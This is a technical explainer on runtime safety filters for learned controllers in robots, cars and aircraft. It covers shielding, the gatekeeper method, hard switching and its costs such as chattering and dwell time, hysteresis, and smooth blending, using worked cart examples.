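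1. It predicts the state after one step of the nominal command.
2. It simulates the backup from that state. If the simulated machine reaches the terminal set, the check succeeds. If the machine enters an unsafe state first, the check fails.
3. If the machine has not reached the terminal set after a fixed number of steps, the check also fails.
4. The machine executes the nominal command if the check succeeded. Otherwise it executes the backup's command for the current state.

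At ten cycles a second, the cart accelerates for two cycles and brakes from the third, with a margin of 36 cm. The monitor returns control to the nominal policy as soon as a nominal command passes the check again, which happens when the cart has slowed to 1.7 m/s. One more step of acceleration uses 35 cm of the margin, and the cart then brakes to a stop about a centimetre from the wall.

If the monitor simulated only three seconds of braking, the check would fail in the first cycle, because the cart needs longer than that to stop. The cart would brake at once, with two metres to spare, and the nominal policy would regain control only when the speed fell below 3 m/s. So in this design, a simulation that is too short causes needless braking but not a crash.

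Bastani builds the backup from two policies. A *recovery policy* brings the machine towards a resting state, and an *equilibrium policy* keeps it there. For a running robot, the first would slow it to a stop and the second would keep it standing. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be another neural network, because the monitor checks its route by simulation every time.

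That proof takes some work if the resting state is unstable, like a pole balanced upright. Bastani uses a standard linear feedback controller for the pole and computes a region around the upright position where this controller provably keeps the pole from falling. This region is the terminal set.

He tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians, or about 8.6 degrees, of upright. He trained the nominal policy on runs of 200 steps. In tests of the same length, the policy was perfectly safe without a shield, and adding one only reduced the distance the cart travelled.

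In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy still performed well on distance, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, every visited state was safe. A shield that had the equilibrium policy but no recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the region around its resting state. The proof for unstable resting states applies only to machines with polynomial equations of motion, and the pole's equations are not polynomial. Bastani approximated them, so the perfect safety record is an experimental result rather than a consequence of the theorem.

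*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends *model predictive shielding* to machines whose motion is partly random. Once this version starts a recovery, it keeps the same recovery plan until the plan fails the check, and only then makes a new one.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses a different weakness: an ordinary backup does not take the task into account. For example, a backup that brakes will stop a car even where it could steer around the obstacle and continue. The paper adds a planner that searches a few steps ahead for commands that make progress and lead only through recoverable states. The planner compares plans using the nominal policy's estimates of long-term reward. The original backup still determines which states are recoverable, so the same safety argument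 applies.

### Searching for a later switch: gatekeeper

Shielding tests whether the backup could keep the system safe if it took over after exactly one nominal step. This test can be too strict when the nominal policy is better than the backup at avoiding the danger.

Suppose the cart is ten metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s when its sensors first detect the wall. The backup brakes at only 0.5 m/s², but this time the nominal policy brakes fully, at 1 m/s², and would stop the cart two metres from the wall if it kept control. Shielding tests one nominal step followed by the weak brake. After that step, the weak brake would need 15.2 m and only 9.6 m would be left, so the check fails and the backup takes over. The cart hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. Bastani's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the machine starts in a state from which the backup can save it.

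The algorithm `gatekeeper`, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced in 2023, also tests later switches. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, set out its theory. It works as follows:

1. A planner supplies the nominal trajectory, the path it wants the machine to follow over the next few seconds. The length of this period is the *search horizon*.
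2. For each possible switching time within the horizon, `gatekeeper` builds a candidate trajectory that follows the nominal path up to that time and the backup afterwards.
3. A candidate is valid if it stays safe until the end of the backup manoeuvre and ends in the terminal set.
4. The algorithm selects one of the valid candidates, usually the one with the latest switch, and the machine commits to it.
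5. If a later search finds no valid candidate, the machine continues along the trajectory it last committed to.

As with shielding, checking a few seconds ahead is enough because a valid candidate ends in the terminal set. The last step is safe because the committed trajectory already contains a complete escape, which the machine can follow even if every later search fails. The guarantee requires one valid trajectory at the start.

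In the example with the weak brake, after t seconds of full braking the cart is moving at 4 − t m/s and is 10 − 4t + t²/2 metres from the wall. The weak brake needs (4 − t)² metres to stop it. After two seconds, the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is four metres from the wall, exactly the distance the weak brake needs. Switching to the weak brake is therefore safe from then on. With a search horizon of three seconds, `gatekeeper` finds a valid candidate and leaves the nominal policy in control. With a horizon of one second, it finds none.

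The search does not help the original cart, whose nominal policy always accelerates towards the wall. When switch times are checked in steps of a tenth of a second, the latest valid switch is at 0.2 seconds, so the cart starts to brake when it would under shielding. Looking further ahead only helps if the nominal policy will itself move the machine to a state from which the backup works.

The longer check also requires more information. Shielding needs only the nominal policy's next command, whereas `gatekeeper` needs a prediction of what the nominal policy will do for several seconds. This prediction is easy to get if a planner supplies a complete path. If the policy is a neural network that steers from camera images, the simulator would also have to predict the images. If a human pilot is flying, nobody can reliably predict the commands that far ahead.

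Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much performance the method can lose. They assign a penalty for departing from the nominal trajectory, which is zero until the switch. No safe trajectory can have a penalty below zero, so the chosen one is worse than the best by at most its own penalty after the switch. For example, if each second away from the nominal trajectory adds one point, the horizon is six seconds and the switch comes after four, the loss is at most two points. The latest switch is always best under this per-second penalty, but an earlier one can be better under other penalties, for example if waiting would force the machine into a much larger detour. They therefore choose the switching time with the lowest penalty.

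*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) instead always selects the valid trajectory with the longest nominal segment. The paper notes that this approach depends on well-constructed backup trajectories, because poor ones force an early switch.

The search is fast because it varies only one number, the switching time. Agrawal and Panagou applied it to aircraft flying in formation around obstacles and areas threatened by weapons. The search found near-optimal solutions in 1% of the time that IPOPT, a general-purpose optimization program, needed for the full problem. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) develops the approach further for aircraft formations in urban air traffic.

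### A comparison from 2026

Kim and colleagues compared `gatekeeper` with model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions, using the same nominal and backup policies for all three methods in each task. Backup barrier functions are a type of smallest-correction filter that adjusts the nominal command so that the machine stays in states from which the backup policy can keep it safe.

`gatekeeper` provably accepts the nominal command in every state where shielding does. Shielding tests a single switching time, one update interval ahead. `gatekeeper`'s search includes that time if its horizon is at least one interval long. If shielding finds a safe switch, `gatekeeper` finds the same one or a later one, and the nominal policy keeps control. This result only compares decisions made in the same state. Once the two filters decide differently, they take the machine through different states,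 so the result does not show which one leaves the nominal policy in control for longer over a whole run.

Kim and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks, with five trials each from random starting conditions. In the first, a robot must travel along a narrow corridor to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's only shelter is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy drives it there. In the second, a car follows its lane on a five-lane highway. Its lane is clear, but another vehicle is moving in the next one. The backup policy moves the car to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

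| Task | Method | Time steps with the nominal command unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | `gatekeeper` | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Corridor | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Corridor | Backup barrier functions | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Highway | `gatekeeper` | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
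| Highway | Backup barrier functions | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |

In the corridor, shielding and backup barrier functions kept the robot safe but sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With `gatekeeper`, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once, then drove to the goal. The goal counts as a safe place to stay, so a trajectory that ends there can be valid even if the robot could not return to the pocket from every point along the way.

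On the highway, the car was safe in its own lane throughout, but shielding and backup barrier functions made it change lanes because their test for safety was whether the lane change was still possible. With `gatekeeper`, the car drove straight on. The nominal segments accepted by its search averaged six seconds, the longest its horizon allowed.

The checks for different switching times do not depend on one another, so running them in parallel can avoid the extra computing time. When Kim and colleagues did this, the average computing time in the corridor fell from 10.86 to 1.30 milliseconds, about the same as for shielding, and the robot behaved identically.

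These results show what a later switch can achieve when the timing matters, but they give little evidence of how often it does. In both tasks, continuing with the nominal policy was safe at moments when an immediate retreat was impossible or pointless. Panagou, who co-invented `gatekeeper`, co-wrote the comparison. The percentages also count a slight correction by the backup barrier functions the same as a complete override.

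The advantage also depends on the search horizon. Kim and colleagues warn that `gatekeeper` behaves almost like shielding when the horizon is short or there are few switching times to choose from. In the corridor, they let it search ten seconds ahead and simulated the backup for another twelve. A poor backup can also hide the advantage, because it leaves fewer states where switching is safe.

### A learned driver with a conventional partner

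A similar pairing is already in production cars. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV driving software. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel and provides redundancy and guardrails. End-to-end means that a learned model covers the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. NVIDIA describes the conventional system's perception and planning software as safety-certified.

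A car with two such systems needs an arbiter, a component that determines which one controls it. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving software, which, judging by its name, may be such an arbiter. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani writes that the conventional system helps to keep vehicles "within safe boundaries", but he does not explain when or how it overrides the AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car always keeps a verified escape.

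## What does hard switching cost?

Hard switching is proven only to keep the machine inside the recoverable set. There, the machine may still shake, swing around its goal without settling, or wait for long periods while the backup has control. Sudden takeovers can also startle a human driver and disrupt a policy that is still learning.

### Chattering

The cart begins to chatter as soon as it reaches the wall. Suppose the cart is at rest, just touching the wall, and the monitor checks the cart every 0.1 seconds. The backup controls the cart when the margin is zero, and the nominal policy controls it when the margin is positive. As before, the nominal policy always commands +1 m/s² and the backup −1 m/s².

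| Time | Distance from wall | Speed towards wall | Margin | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 mm | 0 m/s | 0 mm | −1 |
| 0.1 s | 5 mm | −0.1 m/s | 5 mm | +1 |
| 0.2 s | 10 mm | 0 m/s | 10 mm | +1 |
| 0.3 s | 5 mm | 0.1 m/s | 0 mm | −1 |
| 0.4 s | 0 mm | 0 m/s | 0 mm | −1 |

After 0.4 seconds the cart is back where it started, so the commands −1, +1, +1, −1 repeat indefinitely. The cart never passes the wall, but its acceleration reverses fully every 0.2 seconds, or 18,000 times an hour. Checking more often makes the reversals more frequent. With a check every 0.01 seconds, the cart moves only a tenth of a millimetre, but the command reverses 50 times a second.

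Engineers measure such jolts as *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk is unpleasant for passengers and strains gears and joints. In barrier-function filters, small fluctuations near the boundary can set off chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance and excessive motor wear among its effects. Even a single abrupt switch may be too much for some devices. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to minute changes in control.

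Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) explain in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. The guarantee depends on a model of the machine, which engineers usually estimate from recorded motion. If the recordings contain no such rapid reversals, the real machine may respond to chattering in ways the model does not predict and break a limit that the filter was supposed to enforce.

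Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied a predictive safety filter, which plans a safe path in each cycle and changes the nominal command as little as possible to fit it. Such filters chatter too, because the smallest correction now may lead to a large one a moment later. The researchers had the filter simulate the nominal policy several steps ahead and minimize the sum of its corrections over those steps, so that it intervenes earlier and more gently. On a small quadrotor, looking ten steps ahead reduced the oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 cm.

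A simpler remedy is to penalize every change in the command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues consider this unsuitable for most safety filters, because it also smooths rapid commands that are safe. A nominal policy that needs quick movements would perform worse even far from danger.

Outside disturbances can also cause chattering. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) describes a disturbance, such as a changing wind, that alternately pushes the machine towards and away from the switching boundary. A hard switch can then chatter as fast as the disturbance changes direction. The paper's remedy is to change the control law gradually near the boundary, so that the machine approaches it ever more slowly without crossing it.

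### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

Two controllers that each bring a machine safely to rest can make it unstable when a monitor switches between them. For example, suppose the cart is on an open track, without a wall or a limit on its acceleration, and has to settle at x = 0. Two controllers are available:

- gentle: acceleration = −x − 0.2v;
- strong: acceleration = −4x − 0.2v.

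Both controllers pull the cart towards the target like a spring, and the term −0.2v acts like friction. If the cart passes the target at 1 m/s, it swings out and returns to the target at 0.73 m/s under the gentle controller or 0.85 m/s under the strong one, so the swings die out under either controller.

Now suppose the gentle controller acts whenever the cart is moving away from the target, and the strong one acts whenever the cart is returning. The gentle controller lets the cart travel 0.86 m before it stops. The strong one then pulls it back so hard that it passes the target at 1.59 m/s. Each swing takes about 2.3 seconds and multiplies the speed by 1.59, so after ten swings the cart is moving about 100 times as fast as at the start.

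Stability depends on the timing of the switches as well as on the controllers. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Switched Systems with Lower and Upper Bounds* (2024) constructs a pair of stable linear systems that remain stable when the switches follow a fixed schedule but can diverge when the switches are late. A working safety filter would stop this growth at the edge of the recoverable set, so the machine would keep swinging widely instead of diverging.

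The standard protection is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which each controller must keep control. In the example, each controller has an energy-like quantity that shrinks while it is in charge:

E = (v + 0.1x)² + (k − 0.01)x²,

where k is 1 for the gentle controller and 4 for the strong one. After t seconds under the same controller, its E has fallen to e^(−0.2t) times its initial value.

Switching from gentle to strong can multiply E by up to 3.99/0.99, or about 4.03, because the strong controller's formula gives more weight to distance. Switching back never increases E. If each controller runs for at least 3.5 seconds per turn, the decay over two turns divides E by at least e^1.4, or about 4.06. This is more than the largest possible increase, so a dwell time of 3.5 seconds guarantees that the swings die out. In the unstable pattern, the turns lasted only about 1.5 and 0.8 seconds.

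For stable linear controllers, a sufficient dwell time always exists. *Adaptive Control* (2024) presents a theorem by Geromel and Colaneri that lets a computer find one. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) describes ongoing work to find the shortest possible dwell time. In a safety filter, an unnecessarily long dwell time would keep the backup controller active after the machine has recovered.

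*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits the idea to Morse and Hespanha, who also developed a looser version, the *average dwell time*, which permits some quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough. Jäger and colleagues use these ideas in their 2025 design for a parcel robot to set the minimum time the backup stays in control.

A safety filter can enforce the minimum dwell time for the backup but not for the nominal policy, because the monitor must take over whenever recovery is at risk. The dwell-time theorem also assumes that both controllers are stable, which engineers usually can't prove for a learned policy. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* describes an extension that allows unstable systems if the stable ones are active for a large enough share of the time. A filter that follows this rule may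 therefore have to keep the backup in control even when there is no immediate danger.

### Staying within limits without reaching the goal

Safety limits alone do not stop a car from weaving from one edge of its lane to the other without ever settling in the middle. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add a condition that makes a predictive safety filter also bring the machine to its goal.

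The filter assigns a cost to each planned path, based on how far the machine will be from its goal and how much control effort it will use. The cost of the next plan must then satisfy

next plan's cost ≤ current plan's cost − ζ × current step's cost,

where ζ is a number between a small positive minimum and 1. Suppose the current plan costs 100 and the current step accounts for 10 of that. If ζ is 1, the next plan may cost at most 90. If ζ is 0.1, it may cost 99, which leaves the nominal policy more freedom but allows slower progress. The cost can't fall below zero, yet it must keep falling for as long as the machine is away from its goal. The machine therefore has to converge.

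Milios and colleagues offer two levels of this guarantee. The weaker level keeps the machine within a distance that depends on its starting point and ensures that it eventually reaches the goal, though it may wander on the way. They suggest this level for experiments that collect data over repeated runs. The stronger level also requires the machine to stay at the goal once it gets there. They demonstrated the method on a simulated car with a human driver making two lane changes, where the goal was a moving reference path.

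The filter must be given a goal in advance for the added condition to work. If the nominal policy steers elsewhere, even for a good reason, the filter will treat its commands as a failure to converge and correct them.

### Time lost under the backup

The task often makes no progress while the backup has control. In the corridor test by Kim and colleagues, two of the filters kept sending the robot back to its shelter. Each retreat was safe, but the safety proof does not limit how many there can be.

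Some takeovers happen only because the known recoverable set is too small. Proof methods overestimate where the machine might go, and Maderbacher and colleagues note that this causes unnecessary switches to the backup. In their design, when the monitor rejects a command, it tries to prove that the backup could recover from the states the command would lead to. If the proof succeeds, the monitor adds those states to the recoverable set and no longer intervenes there. If the proof fails, the system searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known set and adds that sequence to the backup.

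In one example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, and the nominal policy tries to keep it as high as possible. The first proof covers only the range from −1 to 2. Another proof raises the top of that range to 4, and two patches raise it to 6 and then 8, so the nominal policy can raise the quantity all the way to the true limit. These proofs take computing time. If a machine cannot finish one before the next command is due, it can switch to the backup and use the result later.

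Even an exact recoverable set can cause needless takeovers. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a machine that has three states: home, away and crashed. The nominal policy moves the machine from home to away and back. The backup keeps the machine at home if it is already there, but would crash it if it were away. Only home is recoverable, so the usual rule never lets the nominal policy act, even though that policy would stay safe forever by itself.

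They therefore treat switching as a reinforcement learning problem. In one version, the monitor earns one point for every step under the nominal policy and receives a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty must outweigh anything the monitor could gain by taking risks:

penalty = −(largest reward per step) / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Here γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states, which the experiments replace with the maximum number of steps in a run. Most of the experiments use a γ of 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, which makes the penalty about −1,485. A violation 400 steps later still has a discounted penalty of 200 points, as much as the monitor could earn by using the nominal policy forever.

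Miller and colleagues compared the learned rule with two rules that look ahead at what the nominal policy would do. One simulates sample paths, while the other computes a region that contains every possible path. Each scenario had three variations, except the fleet, which had one. The table gives the share of time spent under the nominal policy.

| Scenario | Sample paths | All possible paths | Learned rule |
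|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 66–70% | 12–19% | 54–72% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 65–69% | 20–36% | 48–53% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 51–52% | 76–78% | 49–54% |
| Aircraft avoiding ground and buildings | 66% | 65–66% | 86–89% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | not given | 54% | 47% |

The learned rule clearly increased the time the nominal policy spent in control of the single aircraft. In the obstacle and fleet scenarios, it gave the nominal policy less time than the rule that covers all possible paths. Miller and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training. The learned rule had no safety violations in any scenario, while both older rules had violations in at least one cruise-control variation.

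The theorem behind the penalty guarantees safety if training finds the best possible rule, but training a neural network may not find it. Miller and colleagues chose their networks from those that had passed safety tests, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. Unlike the recoverable set, the learned rule may rely on the nominal policy to come back from a state where the backup would fail. So if engineers retrain the nominal policy, they can no longer assume that the switching rule is safe.

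More time under the nominal policy does not always improve performance. In another cruise-control test, Miller and colleagues rewarded the monitor for keeping the vehicle in its intended position instead of for using the nominal policy. This monitor used the nominal policy only 5.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the monitor rewarded for using it, but the vehicle followed its leader at nearly the same average distance.

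### When should control return?

In early Simplex systems, the backup kept control until someone manually re-enabled the main controller. This prevents chattering, but a single bad command can end the mission. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, wanted a learned controller to get control back automatically. They propose two rules for this *reverse switching*:

- simulate the nominal policy for a fixed number of steps, and return control if no takeover would occur in that time;
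- return control once the machine is far enough from the takeover boundary.

Both return rules are stricter than the monitor's test for taking over, so the learned controller does not regain control and lose it again at the next step. A poorly chosen return rule can waste time but does not make the machine unsafe, because the monitor still checks every command from the learned controller after control returns.

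Returning control to the learned controller achieves little if it repeats its mistake. In Neural Simplex, the neural network therefore keeps proposing commands while the backup is in charge, and a training program penalizes the unrecoverable ones. In tests, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. On its own, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 runs before this retraining and in 8 of 1,000 after about 71,000 updates. The number of runs in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

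Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated insulin pump with a controller they had deliberately undertrained. The backup stops the insulin, and the controller regains control if a simulation predicts that the backup won't take over again within the next ten units of time. The controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 updates.

### What hysteresis costs

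*Hysteresis* means using separate thresholds for taking and returning control. Suppose the cart's backup takes over at zero margin but returns control only when the margin reaches 0.5 m. Starting from rest at the wall, the cart takes one second to move half a metre away under the backup. The nominal policy then has control for two seconds, during which it stops the retreat one metre from the wall and accelerates back until the margin is zero. The backup brakes for another second, and the cart touches the wall again. The command now reverses every two seconds instead of every 0.2 seconds.

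The nominal policy has control for half of this cycle, the same share as with chattering. The two commands are equal and opposite, so each must act for the same time for the cart to return to its starting speed. But the nominal policy is now overridden for two seconds at a time, and the cart's average distance from the wall is half a metre instead of half a centimetre.

Hysteresis has a more direct drawback when the cart first approaches the wall, because it delays the return of control to the nominal policy. In the earlier example of model predictive shielding, the backup took over with a margin of 36 cm and returned control after 2.5 seconds. If the return threshold is 0.5 m, braking alone can't reach it, because the margin stays constant under full braking. The cart has to stop, which takes 4.2 seconds, and then back away. The nominal policy regains control after 4.8 seconds, or after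 6.1 seconds if the return threshold is 2 m. Until then, the backup overrides the nominal policy even if its actions would be sensible, such as braking gently.

The rover in Neural Simplex has a similar gap between its thresholds. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over if the next command would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. Control returns to the learned controller only when at least 0.81 m is free. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and had control for an average of 15.6 seconds in those runs. The return threshold only partly explains this duration, since the backup also had to stop the rover, pick a safe direction at random and drive clear of the obstacles. Phan and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference.

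*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) adjusts the return threshold to the situation. One of its conditions for returning control is that the margin would last for a chosen number of steps at its current rate of change. Using the fastest possible rate instead would guarantee no takeover for that number of steps, but might keep the backup in control longer than desired. On the cart, the current rate would be misleading because it is zero during full braking, so this condition would be met at once. The rate under the nominal policy is more informative.

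Engineers often set the thresholds by trial and error. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) reduces chattering with a smoothed form of hysteresis that has three hand-tuned parameters. Some chattering remained, and the paper leaves a more principled method to future work.

### Returning control when the danger has passed

A return rule can also depend on the danger itself. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues describe a drone that meets another aircraft head-on. The backup moves the drone sideways while it keeps flying forward, and control returns once the other aircraft is safely behind it. Suppose the required separation is 8 m, each aircraft's top speed is 10 m/s, the sideways acceleration is 4 m/s² and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. By their formula, the backup takes over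 when the other aircraft is 50 m ahead. Control returns when that aircraft is more than 8 m behind.

The NASA researchers used a program that checks mathematical proofs to prove general safety rules for such systems. One requirement is that the monitor must never return control in a state that would immediately trigger another takeover. The researchers also found a limit on the time between checks. When one drone follows another, this interval must be no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

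In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues use the robot's state to decide when to return control to the learned controller, which they argue makes a fixed dwell time unnecessary. They compute an ellipsoid around the planned path in which the backup provably brings the robot steadily closer to the path. The learned controller regains control when the robot enters this ellipsoid, or a slightly smaller one if the engineers add hysteresis. But the stability argument applies only to controllers that steadily bring the robot closer, and they have not proved that the learned controller does this, so safety still depends on the monitor taking over in time.

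In simulation, shrinking the ellipsoid had no systematic effect. The average deviation from the path during interventions changed by at most 7 cm. Jäger and colleagues explain that the takeover boundary was already well outside the ellipsoid, so the design had a gap between its two thresholds without added hysteresis.

On a real robot with injected faults and a monitor with a half-second lookahead, the average intervention lasted from 2 to almost 9 seconds, depending on the backup and the curve. A fixed dwell time long enough for the slowest recoveries would have kept the backup in control needlessly after the quick ones. When a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot along an urban track, the backup took over only three times in total over three runs, apart from activations at the start and end. The longest of these three interventions lasted 1.05 seconds.

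The design can also switch between backups during a recovery. It starts with one that can recover from further away, then changes to a faster one when that is safe. In simulation, this let the nominal policy stray an average of 44 cm from the path before a takeover, compared with 41 and 39 cm when each backup was used alone. The switching between backups can't go on forever, because each change must be to a faster backup and there are finitely many.

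The extra switch caused some violations on the real robot. When the monitor looked half a second ahead, the robot broke its one-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions with the combined backups, but never with either backup alone. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead prevented all violations, but the monitor took over earlier.

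## How does smooth blending work, and when is it safe?

Blending avoids a sudden takeover by giving the backup policy control gradually. In every cycle, the machine executes a weighted average of the two commands:

executed command = (1 − λ) × nominal command + λ × backup command.

The blending weight λ is the backup's share of control, ranging from 0, where the nominal policy has full control, to 1, where the backup does. The monitor increases λ as the safety margin shrinks.

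On the cart, the nominal command is +1 m/s² and the backup command is −1 m/s², so the executed command is 1 − 2λ m/s². When λ is 0.5, the two commands cancel and the cart keeps a constant speed.

### The exponential weight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, compute the weight as

λ = exp(−βm),

where m is the safety margin, counted as zero if it is negative, and β is a positive number that engineers choose. The weight is 1 at zero margin and falls towards 0 as the margin grows.

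For the cart, let β be 1 per metre. At a margin of 2 m, λ is 0.14 and the command is +0.73 m/s², so the cart still accelerates, but less than under the nominal policy. At a margin of 0.5 m, λ is 0.61 and the command is −0.21 m/s², so the cart brakes gently. The table shows the cart's run from its usual start, 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with ten updates a second.

| Time | Margin | λ | Command |
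|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 0.14 | +0.73 |
| 0.1 s | 1.30 m | 0.27 | +0.46 |
| 0.2 s | 0.71 m | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| 0.3 s | 0.29 m | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 s | 0.08 m | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| 0.5 s | 0.02 m | 0.98 | −0.96 |

Under model predictive shielding, the same cart accelerates fully for two cycles and then brakes fully, so its commanded acceleration changes by 2 m/s² from one cycle to the next. With blending, the largest such change is 0.51 m/s².

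The disadvantage of blending is that the backup interferes earlier. At the start, the cart loses about a quarter of its acceleration, although it could safely accelerate at full strength for two more cycles. The exponential weight never reaches zero, but it has little effect far from danger. At a margin of 5 m, the backup's share is 0.7%.

The number β sets how late the backup takes over. The two policies have equal shares at a margin of 0.69/β, which is 69 cm if β is 1 and 14 cm if β is 5. A large β keeps the nominal policy in control for longer but makes the takeover more abrupt.

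### Why the machine stays in the recoverable set

A blended controller is safe if the backup has full control at the edge of the recoverable set. More exactly, a machine that starts in the set never leaves it if four conditions hold:

- The recoverable set is forward invariant under the backup policy.
- λ is 1 wherever the margin is zero.
- The executed command changes continuously with the state, and not too steeply.
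- The set of allowed commands is convex.

Hard switching also relies on the first condition, which holds if the model is accurate and the monitor simulates the backup all the way into a terminal set.

The short proof by van Wijk and colleagues relies mainly on the second condition. The margin changes continuously, so it would have to reach zero before becoming negative. At zero, the executed command is exactly the backup's, and the backup keeps the machine in the set. The proof works for any blending weight that reaches 1 at the edge of the set, so engineers can choose how the weight varies inside the set for comfort or performance.

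The third condition is local Lipschitz continuity, which means that near any state, a small change in the state changes the command by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution, and that the command just inside the edge is already close to the backup's. The cart's margin falls at the rate 2v(1 − λ), where v is its speed. Near the edge, this rate is about 2vβ times the margin, so the margin shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Hard switching at zero margin violates the condition because the command jumps from +1 to −1 there.

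This condition also restricts the nominal policy, unlike the proof for hard switching. In the version by Singletary and colleagues, the nominal command may jump over time, as when a pilot suddenly pulls the stick, but it must vary continuously with the machine's state. A neural network made of standard layers normally meets this requirement, but a policy that steers hard left on one side of a line and hard right on the other does not.

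A set of commands is convex if every weighted average of two commands in the set is also in it. The cart's range from −1 to +1 m/s² is convex, so the blended command never exceeds what the motor can deliver. The command set of a thruster that can only be off or at full power is not convex, because the thruster cannot run at a power in between. Even when the set is convex and the machine can carry out the average, the average may not make sense. For example, averaging a swerve to the left around an obstacle with an equal swerve to the right gives a command to drive straight at it.

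### Updating often enough

The theorem assumes that λ changes continuously with the margin, but a computer updates it at intervals. If β is 2 instead of 1 and the cart still gets ten updates a second, its margins at successive updates are 2, 1.21, 0.45 and −0.05 m. At a margin of 0.45 m, the backup's share is only 40%, so the cart is still accelerating slightly when it should be braking hard. It hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s, although the weight satisfies every condition of the theorem.

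Between two updates, the cart loses at most a fraction 2βd of its margin, where d is the distance it travels in that time. The margin therefore stays positive if β is below 1/(2d). At about 4.1 m/s and ten updates a second, d is 0.41 m and this limit is about 1.2 per metre. At the same speed and 400 updates a second, it is about 49 per metre.

Even with β at 1, the cart stops less than a millimetre from the wall. The theorem guarantees only that the margin won't become negative. To allow for sensor and model errors, engineers can subtract a reserve from the margin before they compute λ, so the backup has full control before the true margin is used up.

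### No optimization and no gradients

In each cycle, a blending monitor only has to find the margin by simulating the backup and then average the two commands.

A smallest-correction filter built on the same simulated margin needs more computation. To calculate how each possible command would change the margin, it needs the margin's gradient, which describes how the margin responds to a small change in each state variable. Van Wijk and colleagues calculate that, for a machine with n state variables, the simulation alone requires solving n equations and the gradient adds n² more, so a quadrotor with 13 variables requires 182 equations instead of 13. The filter must then solve an optimization problem with a separate constraint for each point it checks along the simulated path. They add that certification rules may exclude software that solves such large problems during operation.

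Blending avoids this because λ depends only on the size of the margin, which does not need to have a gradient everywhere. A monitor can therefore combine several limits, such as a minimum altitude and a fence, by using the smallest margin, although this creates kinks where the smallest margin switches from one limit to another.

But without a gradient, the monitor cannot determine which part of a command is dangerous. Suppose a drone is flying close alongside a fence. A smallest-correction filter could block any movement towards the fence and leave the harmless forward motion unchanged. A blended controller weakens the whole nominal command, including the forward motion.

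### From racing drones to fighter jets

The main early demonstration was on a racing drone. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) wanted to keep a human-piloted drone inside a box of airspace, with all computation on a 10-gram microcontroller. They note that a backup barrier filter, which needs gradients, typically requires a desktop-grade processor to run in real time. The 2020 version of their blending method had run only in simulation because it tended to get stuck near the boundary when the model was inaccurate or disturbances were large.

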